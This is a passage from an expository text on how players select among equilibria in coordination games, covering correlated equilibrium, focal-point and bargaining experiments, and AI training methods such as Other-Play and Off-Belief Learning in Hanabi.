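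Adriani and colleagues suggest that how much people mind getting less than their partner may depend on the partner's gender. If so, gender changes how much the players value the outcomes, and a matrix of their true preferences would include its effect. The measure of expectations was a single yes-or-no guess, though, so it may have missed some differences. Adriani and colleagues also report that Anne Boschini and colleagues found no gender effect in a large Swedish sample in 2014, so it is unsafe to treat Holm's figures as a fixed fact about Sweden.

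A partner's country can also help a player predict what the partner will choose. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, recruited more than 1,000 people online, mostly from India and the United States. Their game had two equilibria with very unequal payoffs and a third with equal payoffs but a slightly lower total. Participants living in India chose the strategies leading to unequal payoffs significantly more often than those in the United States. A player who expects a foreign partner to behave like her neighbours could therefore fail to coordinate, even though both have a rule that works at home. Such differences may last. In a news report, *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), Jackson says that one culture can settle into obeying the law and another into breaking it, and that both patterns can be very resilient.

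### A coin that both players can see

A coin toss can break the symmetry between players without always giving the same person less. In the battle of the sexes, suppose A and B both go to Luigi's if the coin lands heads and to Fabio's if it lands tails. They always meet, and each gets 2 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. Without a signal, the equilibrium that treats them alike gives each only 2/3. Neither wants to deviate after the toss, because going to the other restaurant would mean eating alone.

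Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device selects a pair of actions (a, b) with probability P(a, b) and tells each player only her own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring the advice. For player 1, this means that for every action a that the device might recommend and every alternative a′,

Σ_b P(a, b) × [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

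The same must hold for player 2. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two recommendations are independent, so neither player can learn anything about the other's recommendation from her own.

Private advice can sometimes do better than a public coin toss. Suppose two drivers can each yield or press on. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both press on. If only one presses on, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A device picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver yields, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only her own move. A driver told to press on knows that the other will yield, so she follows the advice. If she is told to yield, the other is equally likely to yield or press on, so yielding is worth 4 to her and pressing on is worth 3.5. Both drivers therefore follow the advice and get 5 on average. If both could see the whole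 recommendation, a driver who knew the other was about to yield would always press on, and no public signal could give both of them more than about 4.7.

For a public signal to work, the players have to know what each other knows, as well as how the coin landed. Suppose A and B watch the toss through separate windows, and anyone who sees nothing goes to their own favourite restaurant. A sees the coin land heads, which means Luigi's. If she thinks B missed it, she expects him at Fabio's and goes there herself. Now suppose B also saw it and A knows he did, but B thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that she knows he saw it. Luigi's is then worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to him and Fabio's is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so he goes to Fabio's. A goes to Luigi's and eats alone, although both of them saw the coin. Further doubts about what the other knows can cause the same problem, so it helps to toss the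 coin on a table between them.

A and B also need to agree beforehand which side of the coin stands for which restaurant, whereas an announcement of "Luigi's" already has a meaning they share. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have argued that many conventions are best understood as correlated equilibria. Drivers at traffic lights, for example, share a rule for responding to the colours, and the lights determine who goes first each time.

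Economists call a random event a sunspot if it has no effect on preferences, resources or technology but still changes what people do because they expect others to respond to it. David Cass and Karl Shell developed the idea in the early 1980s. In *The power of sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2019) tested it by showing participants in a coordination game random signals that had no bearing on payoffs. When the signals were public and easy to notice, participants came to coordinate on them without being told to. According to an earlier version of the study, the signals drew play away from the risk-dominant equilibrium.

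Participants also followed private signals that were highly correlated with their partners', even though doing so was not an equilibrium. So people may act on a signal that their partner has probably but not certainly received, without the full chain of mutual knowledge that the theory requires. When participants had private signals as well as a public one, the public signal had less influence.

Shared information about the payoffs can coordinate people in much the same way. In the global-games argument, private estimates of the payoffs leave only one equilibrium. Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues show in *Coordination with Local Information* (2016) that several equilibria can return if some players share sources. If one of two players sees everything the other sees and something more, she can predict exactly what he will do, and her best choice is to match him unless her extra information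 is extreme. Whatever they both see can then determine which equilibrium they play. In a very large group where each player has a single source, several equilibria remain only if a substantial fraction of the group has the same source.

### Watching a partner prepare

A player may also see signs of what her partner intends to do. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, models hunters who must bring either stag-hunting gear or nets for small game. Each glimpses the other's equipment and identifies it correctly with probability p. Either hunter can then call off the hunt by making a noise that scares the animals away, after which both prepare again. Each new attempt delays the eventual payoff and multiplies it by a factor δ slightly below 1.

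If nobody ever makes a mistake, both equilibria of the stag hunt survive. A hunter who is certain that her partner will always bring nets has nothing to wait for. But suppose he brings stag gear by mistake with a small probability ε at each attempt. She can bring stag gear every time and call off the hunt until he appears to have brought it too. If her glimpses are always accurate and catching the stag is worth a, this plan is worth

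εa / (1 − δ(1 − ε)).

In one of Kuhle's examples, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2.9 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0.1 and the other gets 3. Hare is risk dominant by a wide margin. If one hunter's partner brings stag gear one time in a hundred and each delay reduces her payoff by 0.1 per cent, waiting until he does is worth about 3.64 to her. Hunting hare straight away is worth about 2.90, so she should wait.

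The glimpses must be very accurate because mistakes are rare. If they are right 99 per cent of the time, about half of the sightings of stag gear are false alarms, and the plan is worth only about 1.95. At 99.9 per cent, it is worth about 3.35 and is again better than hunting hare. Kuhle proves that for any fixed rate of mistakes, the probability that both players end up hunting stag approaches 1 in every equilibrium as the glimpses become more accurate and delays reduce payoffs less.

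The global-games argument also adds a little uncertainty to the original matrix, and in this example it selects hare. Players in a global game receive noisy information about the payoffs, while Kuhle's hunters receive noisy information about each other's plans. The information about plans is exogenous to the simple stag hunt but endogenous to the longer game in which planning, scouting and revising are moves.

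Seeing the other hunter's equipment is also more useful than hearing a promise, which a player might make whatever she intended to do. Kuhle's hunters don't need to believe each other, because each can refuse to start the hunt until the other's equipment looks right. If hunters could force the hunt to begin without penalty, one who brought stag gear would lose this protection, and all the original equilibria would return as long as mistakes were rare enough. A penalty larger than a lone hare hunter's payoff restores the selection of stag, but a small penalty may not be enough.

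## Experiments in which payoffs and outside cues compete

Labels, precedents and public signals work best when players don't mind which equilibrium they reach. In the battle of the sexes, each player prefers a different equilibrium, so even if a label shows both of them where to meet, one has to accept the smaller payoff. Schelling expected that player to give way if they would lose much more by failing to coordinate, but in the laboratory a ten-cent difference between the two payoffs can be enough to prevent this.

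### Sears Tower and the letter X

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people in Chicago to imagine that they and a student at the University of Chicago each had to choose between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When both players would get $100 for choosing the same building, whichever it was, 90 per cent of 60 participants chose Sears Tower. Two participants picked at random would therefore choose the same building 82 per cent of the time.

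The researchers then changed the payoffs by a dollar. Meeting at Sears Tower gave player 1 $100 and player 2 $101, while meeting at the AT&T Building gave player 1 $101 and player 2 $100. Only about 60 per cent of 99 participants chose Sears Tower, which lowered the chance of meeting to about 52 per cent. When the larger payoff was $110, about half chose each building, so they were no more likely to meet than if they had chosen at random.

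These payoffs were imaginary. In a second set of games, Crawford and colleagues paid participants and labelled the options X and Y. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
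| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

In the second row, player 1 gives up only 10 cents by matching on X rather than Y, but she loses at least $5 if the players fail to match. X is the better choice for her if she thinks the probability that her partner will choose it is above 5.1/10.1, or about 50.5 per cent. She had some reason to think so, because three quarters of participants had chosen X when the payoffs were equal. But pairs with this tiny conflict of interest matched only 38 per cent of the time.

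With a 10-cent difference in payoffs, most players in both roles chose the option that their partner preferred, so greed does not explain their failure to coordinate. Once the difference was a dollar or more, most players in both roles chose the option that they preferred themselves.

In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the amount of money at stake to test whether participants had not thought hard because the sums were small. Higher stakes led more players to coordinate on the salient label when the payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when each player preferred a different option. So carelessness is probably not the main problem.

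### The level-k explanation

Crawford and colleagues explained the reversal with a version of level-k theory in which the other players imagine level-0 players, but none actually exist. These imagined players choose X more often than not when the payoffs are equal. When the payoffs differ, they ignore the labels and choose the option they prefer with some probability p above ½, regardless of the size of the difference.

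If p = 0.52, a level-1 player 1, who prefers Y, believes that her partner is at level 0 and will choose his own favourite, X, with probability 0.52. In the game with a 10-cent difference, her expected payoff is 5 × 0.52 = $2.60 from X and 5.1 × 0.48 = $2.45 from Y, so she chooses X. In the game with a dollar difference, her expected payoff from X is still $2.60, but Y now gives her 6 × 0.48 = $2.88, so she chooses Y. A level-1 player 2 reasons in the same way with X and Y reversed, so two level-1 players fail to coordinate in both games.

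A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner. She therefore insists on her favourite in the 10-cent game, where she expects him to give way, and gives way in the dollar game, where she expects him to insist.

If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, 70 per cent of player 1s and 30 per cent of player 2s should choose X in the 10-cent game. The actual figures were 78 and 28 per cent. In the games with larger payoff differences, the predictions swap to 30 and 70 per cent. The actual figures were 33 and 61 per cent in the dollar game and 36 and 60 per cent in the $5 game. The model does worst when the payoffs are equal, because it predicts that everybody will choose X.

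This is a good fit for such a simple model, but p has to lie between 0.505 and 0.545 to produce the reversal, and nobody measured p independently. The model also fits the skyscraper answers poorly. It implies that players in the two roles would make very different choices, yet with a one-dollar difference 61 per cent of player 1s and 58 per cent of player 2s chose Sears Tower. It also implies that labels would be useless whenever the players' interests conflict at all, because labels only break ties in this model.

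### Claiming discs on a table

That last prediction is too strong. In 2013 Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui published an experiment that framed the same kind of problem as a negotiation. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Two players saw a grid with their two bases on opposite sides and discs in between, each disc worth a stated amount of money. Without communicating, each player chose which discs to claim. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise each got the value of the discs they had claimed.

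In half of the 24 layouts, some discs were closer to one base and some to the other, which suggested the rule "take the discs on your side". In the other half, the researchers moved the same discs to the middle of the table, where this rule didn't help. They also varied whether the players could share the money equally. In ten layouts each player could get £5, and in ten others one disc was worth £1 more, so the most equal division of all the money was £6 and £5.

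Players strongly favoured the discs on their own side, even when this gave one player more than the other. They earned more of the available money when the discs' closeness could guide them than when it couldn't, whether or not their interests conflicted. But the extra pound made closeness markedly less effective.

Several features of the table may explain why the cue still influenced choices here. Crawford and colleagues wrote each option as a division of money labelled with a letter, so participants compared two divisions directly. On the table, players had to claim different objects, and a disc near someone's base can seem to belong to them. Closeness may also be a stronger cue than the letter X. But the strength of the cue can't fully explain the result, because Sears Tower was an even stronger cue and lost most of its effect over a difference of one hypothetical dollar.

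### When players know only their own payoffs

People outside a laboratory rarely know exactly what an agreement is worth to someone else. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) expected players to rely more on closeness if they couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. The researchers gave 118 students at the University of East Anglia 30 layouts each, with two discs per layout and no feedback, then paid them for one layout chosen at random.

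A disc could now be worth different amounts to the two players. For each player, one disc was worth £10 and the other £11, or one was worth £5 and the other £16. The game was a battle of the sexes if both players valued the same disc more, while their interests agreed if they valued different discs more. Some layouts showed all the values, some showed each player only their own, and some showed neither player which disc was worth more. In a comparison game without conflict, each disc was worth £10 to both players.

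When each player sees only their own values for the discs, neither can infer the other's. Suppose the discs are worth £5 and £16. If both players always take the closer disc, they always agree, and each earns £10.50 on average. If both always take the disc that is worth more to them, they agree only half the time, and each earns £8 on average. With values of £10 and £11, the gap is much wider, at £10.50 against £5.50. Taking the more valuable disc is also an equilibrium, but it is worse for both players.

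The table shows how often two participants matched at random would have agreed.

| What players knew | Values | One disc closer to each player | Discs equally far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discs equally valuable | £10, £10 | 80% | 48% |
| Both players' values, in conflict | £10, £11 | 58% | 47% |
| Both players' values, in conflict | £5, £16 | 52% | 47% |
| Only their own values | £10, £11 | 52% | 48% |
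| Only their own values | £5, £16 | 51% | 47% |
| Neither player's values | £10, £11 | 64% | 50% |
| Neither player's values | £5, £16 | 62% | 46% |

Closeness was no more useful when players had private information than when they knew that their interests conflicted, although Isoni and colleagues had expected it to be. With values of £10 and £11, players agreed significantly less often when they knew only their own values than when they both knew of the conflict.

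Players' own payoffs affected their choices. When the closer disc was worth £11 to a player and the other disc £10, 81 per cent claimed only the closer one. When the values were reversed, 48 per cent did. With values of £16 and £5, the figures were 92 and 26 per cent. The players who took the far disc for £16 probably reasoned that if their partner was equally likely to take either disc, they might as well try for the larger amount. As a result, average earnings in the £5 and £16 game were about £7, well below the £10.50 that players would have averaged if everyone had claimed only the closer disc.

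Hiding all the values helped only partly. A player who doesn't know which disc is worth more has no reason to take the far one, so this game is equivalent to the one with equal values. Even so, about 20 per cent of those who claimed a single disc took the far one, compared with 9 per cent when the discs were equally valuable.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Earlier experiments had found that information about money affects bargainers when theory implies that it shouldn't. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979), and Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982), had pairs of people exchange offers about how to divide lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was her chance of winning her own prize, and the two prizes could differ. If the players failed to agree, neither could win.

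The lottery removes the need to know how much each player values money. A player who wins a prize M with probability t and otherwise gets nothing has an expected utility of

t × u(M) + (1 − t) × u(0).

Expected utility theory allows any scale that preserves a player's choices, so we can set u(M) = 1 and u(0) = 0. Her expected utility is then t, her chance of winning, regardless of the size of the prize or how cautious she is. Nash's bargaining theory selects the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. Here that product is t(1 − t), which is largest when each player gets half the tickets. Using the original utilities would only multiply the product by a constant, so the predicted division would be the same. Knowing the other player's prize should therefore make no difference.

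For example, suppose A can win $20 and B can win $5. If each gets half the tickets, A's expected earnings are $10 and B's are $2.50. For both to have the same expected earnings, $4, A would have to get 20 per cent of the tickets and B 80 per cent.

Players who knew only their own prizes tended to divide the tickets about equally. When they knew both prizes, their agreements moved towards equal expected earnings. Isoni and colleagues describe this as a broad tendency across these experiments. Roth and Murnighan varied what each player knew and found that the shift depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. That player had more to gain from pointing out the difference.

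In 1981, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested whether any fact about the other player's prize would give bargainers something to argue about. They stated the prizes in chips, which each player exchanged for money at a private rate. Knowing how many chips the other player could win did not have the same effect as knowing how much money, although in theory the two should have mattered equally. Bargainers apparently took claims to equal money seriously but considered claims to equal chips arbitrary.

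Whether the prizes count as outside information depends on how a theorist writes the payoffs. If she writes them in dollars, the prizes are part of the game. If she writes them in utilities and ignores differences of scale, as Nash, Harsanyi and Selten did, the prizes are left out of the game and are exogenous, like a label. The bargainers still used them. A theorist could reply that people who care about each other's earnings have utilities that depend on more than their own tickets. This would make the theory consistent with the results, but she could no longer use it to predict an agreement without measuring how much the bargainers care.

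### Limited reasoning, fairness or a missing "we"

Fairness explains the lottery results better than it explains the failures to coordinate. When Crawford and colleagues offered $5 and $5.10, both ways of matching gave one player 10 cents more than the other, so a preference for equal shares gave no reason to choose either or to risk getting nothing. In a 2020 experiment, Isoni and colleagues added a third type of game to separate the effects of conflict and inequality, and found that conflict caused most of the drop in coordination.

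But people do seem reluctant to take an advantage that a cue gives them. In the 2019 experiment, when both players knew that one disc was worth £11 to both of them and the other £10, 77 per cent of players claimed only the closer disc if it was worth £10, and 62 per cent did if it was worth £11. With values of £5 and £16 this reluctance disappeared, as 58 per cent claimed only the closer disc if it was worth £5 and 66 per cent did if it was worth £16. Level-k theory can produce the same pattern without any concern for fairness, as it does for the letters X and Y.

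Level-k reasoning also explains why players with private information chose the more valuable disc. It can't explain why closeness still attracted many of them, or why it improved coordination when interests openly conflicted. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden's three-option games show how easily people change their approach. One option paid the two players 10 and 9, and another paid them 9 and 10. When the third option paid 9 to each, 69 per cent chose it, though the level-k model implies that nobody above level 0 should. When it paid 9 and 8, only 5.6 per cent chose it, as one would expect from level-k theory, even though it was still the odd one out.

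The third possibility is that a conflict of interest stops people from thinking of themselves as "we", which team reasoning requires. Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski studied players' reasoning directly and found more team reasoning when interests agreed and more level-k reasoning when they conflicted. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) links players' sense of belonging to a group with their success at coordinating, although only in games without a conflict. Even the possibility of a conflict might weaken this sense, which could explain why hiding all the values did not fully restore coordination. Isoni and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also that the games with hidden values were harder to understand, and their data can't separate the two.

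Their 2025 experiment gives stronger evidence that some people keep thinking as a pair. They changed one rule of the disc game so that players who claimed the same disc lost only that disc. Claiming every disc then does at least as well as any other choice, whatever the partner does, so the researchers expected a player at level 1 or above to claim them all. If both players do this, both get nothing. Among 100 participants, the share who claimed every disc ranged from 35 to 63 per cent across the 24 layouts. Most of the others claimed one side of the most equal division, and players claimed nearby discs more often than distant ones.

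This restraint could come from a norm against grabbing as well as from team reasoning. It can even be a best response, because a player who expects her partner to claim everything loses nothing by leaving him half. But she must be certain that he will claim every disc she leaves, since if she has any doubt about a disc, she does better to claim it herself.

None of the three explanations covers all the experiments. On balance, a mixture of team reasoning and level-k reasoning comes closest, in which conflict makes people more likely to use level-k reasoning. But Isoni and colleagues built a model of this kind before their 2019 experiment, and it wrongly predicted what would happen when they hid some or all of the payoffs.

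### When payoffs take over

When players prefer the same outcome, they mostly follow the payoffs, even if a cue points to a different outcome. In some of the 2019 games, players earned £11 each if they took the far discs and £10 each if they took the closer ones. With all the values visible, 69 per cent claimed only the far disc, compared with 77 per cent who claimed only the better-paid disc when closeness didn't favour either outcome. The misleading cue reduced the chance of agreement from 66 to 56 per cent. When the payoffs were £16 and £5, the cue had no significant effect.

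The theory in *The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2021) accounts for this difference. Each player starts with an impulse to choose one option, then considers her partner's likely impulse and adjusts her choice if necessary. Suppose a player's impulse is to take the closer disc, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her partner has the same impulse. With payoffs of £10 and £11, following her impulse is worth £7 on average and switching to the far disc is worth £3.30. With payoffs of £5 and £16, following it is worth £3.50 and switching is worth £4.80, so she switches, and her partner can work out that she will. Payoffs therefore determine the choice only if the gap between them is large enough to override the players' impulses. Kets and colleagues show that making the worse outcome more attractive can leave both players worse off, because it makes them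 unsure again which option to choose.

When players' interests conflict, a larger payoff gap also weakens the cue, but they have no mutually preferred outcome to coordinate on instead. Among players who claimed exactly one disc and knew all the values, 91 per cent took the closer one when the discs were equally valuable. That share fell to 73 per cent when the players disagreed over £1, and only a further 8 points, to 65 per cent, when they disagreed over £11.

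Few participants consistently followed either kind of information. Of the 118, only 4 took the closer disc every time it was an option, and only 3 always took the more valuable one. People who followed closeness in one game were somewhat more likely to follow it in another, but most switched as the payoffs and the information changed. Seeing a partner follow a cue when nothing was at stake between the players is therefore only weak evidence that he will follow it when it costs him money.

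## Training AI agents to coordinate from the structure of a task

The participants in these experiments already shared habits from a lifetime of experience. An AI agent that learns a game from scratch in a simulator starts with none, but it forms habits during training, and another agent trained on the same game may form different ones. Since 2020, researchers have developed training methods that use only the structure of the task to lead separately trained agents to play in compatible ways.

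### Why self-play fails with strangers

The usual way to train agents for a game is self-play, in which one learning program controls all the players and keeps adjusting their strategies to improve the result. Self-play has produced superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same minimum average result, whatever the opponent does.

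In a cooperative game, it matters a great deal which equilibrium the agents learn. For example, two agents might score 1 if they choose the same lever out of ten identical ones, and 0 otherwise. One training run may settle on lever two and another on lever seven, depending on the random numbers each started from. Agents from the same run always score 1 together, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0.

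Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build a pile for each of five colours, in order of rank from 1 to 5, and each card they place correctly earns a point, up to 25. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one or use a token to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it. Three misplayed cards end the game, usually with a score of zero.

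Hints are scarce, so players do better when they give them extra meanings. In one training run, "blue" might come to mean "play your newest card". The five colours work alike, so "red" could come to mean that in another run. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted one particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while a separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

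An agent's self-play score is its score with its training partner, and its cross-play score is its score with an independently trained partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which established Hanabi as a benchmark, reported that agents from different training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired.

### A task without names

Researchers model games like Hanabi as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). At every step the task has a state, which in Hanabi includes the deck, hands, piles and remaining tokens. Each agent observes part of the state and chooses an action. The actions, sometimes together with chance, determine the next state and a reward that all agents share.

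An agent must choose its actions based on its own history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each possible history. J(π¹, π²) is the average total reward when one agent follows π¹ and the other follows π². The agents share the reward, so their interests don't conflict, and their difficulty is choosing compatible policies.

In zero-shot coordination, the designers share only a general learning method. They don't agree on names for the actions or on the random numbers that start training, so the renaming test applies to the learning method itself. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, distinguish this problem from ad-hoc teamplay, where the partner may be a person or an agent that learned by a different method.

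### How Other-Play works

Other-Play changes self-play so that an agent can't rely on its partner breaking symmetries the same way. The designer first lists the task's symmetries. For a Dec-POMDP, a symmetry renames states, actions and observations together and leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square room, swapping left and right is a symmetry as long as the swap applies to both what the robot sees and how it moves.

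Write Φ for the set of symmetries, and φ(π) for the policy that plays like π after the renaming φ. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where E_φ is the average over all the symmetries in Φ, each equally likely.

This average equals the score that the agents would get if both renamed their policies at random, independently of each other. The proof takes two steps:

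- Applying the same symmetry ψ to both agents changes nothing, so J(π¹, φ(π²)) = J(ψ(π¹), ψφ(π²)).
- If φ is equally likely to be any symmetry, so is the combination ψφ, because combining every symmetry with ψ only puts the list in a different order. The second agent's renaming is therefore independent of ψ.

Averaging over ψ as well gives

J_OP(π) = E_ψ,χ [ J(ψ(π¹), χ(π²)) ] = J(π_Φ),

where χ is an independent random symmetry, and π_Φ is the symmetrised policy, in which each agent draws its own symmetry before the game and plays π under that renaming.

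Separately trained agents are already in this position. A learning method that can't use names is equally likely to produce any renamed version of a policy, so two designers who use it get independent draws from those versions. Other-Play selects the policy that does best under these conditions. Hu and colleagues conclude that a designer whose counterpart uses Other-Play can't do better than to use it too, and that no other shared method would give both a higher average score. Treutlein and colleagues qualify this conclusion by showing that several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score.

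Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever in the earlier example because it is the only one that stays the same under every renaming. In 30 training runs with each method, self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed with others, while Other-Play agents scored 0.9 with both.

Nobody can calculate the average exactly in a game as large as Hanabi, so the training program recolours the cards separately for each agent at the start of every game. When one agent hints "red", its partner may receive "green". A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" no longer works, because the colour the partner receives changes from game to game. The hint still works literally, because the partner learns which of its cards share a colour and can see which pile they belong to. The program leaves the ranks unchanged because players must build the piles in order.

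Other-Play thus uses only endogenous information, but the designer must supply part of it as a list of symmetries. The agents give up any convention that depends on telling interchangeable things apart, so they still have to guess among identical options.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hanabi has 120 symmetries, one for each way of swapping the card colours. In 2020, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest learning method for the game. They also tested training agents on an extra task, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard. They trained twelve agents for each combination of these methods, using four network designs.

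| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved performance in cross-play while barely reducing it in self-play. But the prediction task alone, which has nothing to do with symmetry, helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on what they actually knew about their cards.

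Removing colour codes still left other private conventions possible. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Recolouring doesn't disrupt this convention, because it treats all colours alike, but a partner from another training run wouldn't have learned it. The agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while those with larger networks developed more varied strategies and scored lower when paired with each other.

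Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. But even with the Other-Play agent, 45 per cent of games ended because the team ran out of lives, compared with 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The averages include points scored before the team ran out of lives, so they would be lower under the usual rule.

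An agent that scores more points with people isn't necessarily one they like playing with. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents and rate them. People gave the Other-Play agent low ratings, about the same as those for a program with hand-written rules, even though it had the best average score with the other AI agents in the researchers' collection. One reason may be that it sometimes played cards it should have known were unplayable. Such plays made up 43 per cent of the agents' card plays that people marked as questionable. The study included no plain self-play agent, so it doesn't contradict the result from 2020.

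Cross-play is also an imperfect test of how well an agent coordinates with a stranger, because the agents being paired usually come from runs of the same code with different random seeds. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents with the same architecture may carry hidden information about each other. They prefer to train an agent with a large and varied population of partners.

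*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. The researchers varied details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 implementations that learned to play well enough. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The small difference suggests that such programming details matter little. But one team wrote all the versions, so the test doesn't show what happens when separate teams interpret the method differently, for example by listing different symmetries.

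### Off-Belief Learning

The colour-blind code for "play your fifth card" is a problem because an agent can read a private meaning into its partner's actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this cause. If a partner hints that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green, but the agent would need a convention to infer that it is also playable. Information that the rules guarantee is called grounded, and an agent can use it without knowing anything about how its partner thinks.

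Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret all past actions as if a fixed reference policy, π₀, had taken them. The simplest reference policy chooses at random among the legal moves, so its hints are still true but have no intention behind them. The agent learns its own policy, π₁, on the assumption that everyone will play well from now on and interpret actions in the same way.

After a history h, the agent works out how likely each possible situation would be if π₀ had produced it. It then gives each action a the value

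Q(a | h) = the average future reward if the agent does a now and everyone follows π₁ afterwards,

and chooses a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/T). The temperature T controls how random the choice is. When T is small, the agent nearly always takes the best action and splits its choice evenly between equally good ones.

In a game where players take turns, this procedure has only one result. At the last move, the reference policy determines the player's beliefs. Those beliefs determine the value of each action, and so the probability that the player chooses it. The second-to-last player can then predict the last move, and the same reasoning continues back to the start. Designers who agree on π₀ and T therefore arrive at the same policy without agreeing on names or listing symmetries.

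Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. They gain 10 for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code and earn 10 with their training partners. With partners from other runs, they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise, because "on" is as likely to mean "cat" as "dog".

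With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as the choice of a random player, so he learns nothing from it. A guess would be worth 0 on average, so he takes 0.5 instead. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob can see the pet whatever her reasons were, and he earns 10. Alice expects this, so using the light is worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier, and every pair of agents earns 5.

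Level-k reasoning gives a different result. Off-Belief Learning treats only past actions as random, but a level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random in the future too. She thinks he might guess wrong even if he can see the pet, so she ends the game for a reward of 1.

A designer can repeat the procedure, using the trained policy as the new reference policy. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's past actions as those of a level-1 agent. If the partner passes up a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner knows something it doesn't. This brings conventions back, but separate runs should develop the same ones because each level builds on the one below. The table compares four levels with Other-Play in two-player Hanabi, using the same network. The last column gives scores when playing with an agent trained to imitate human players.

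| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |

Level 1 loses about three points in self-play because it infers nothing from a partner's choices. Higher levels recover nearly all of these points and keep most of that gain with partners they did not train with.

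In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much agents and people rely on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only what the rules guaranteed. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 agents, 21.7 for level-5 agents and 26.2 for people on an online platform whose community teaches a system of conventions.

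People relied more on conventions than the agents did. The difference came mainly from hints that pointed to a different card from the one they touched, which no level of agent learned to use well. Yet the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52, so relying more on conventions doesn't necessarily mean playing better.

Off-Belief Learning is weaker when players move at the same time. In a one-step matching game, it reduces to self-play because there are no past actions to reinterpret. A designer can have the players move in sequence and hide earlier moves from later players, but the result may depend on the order.

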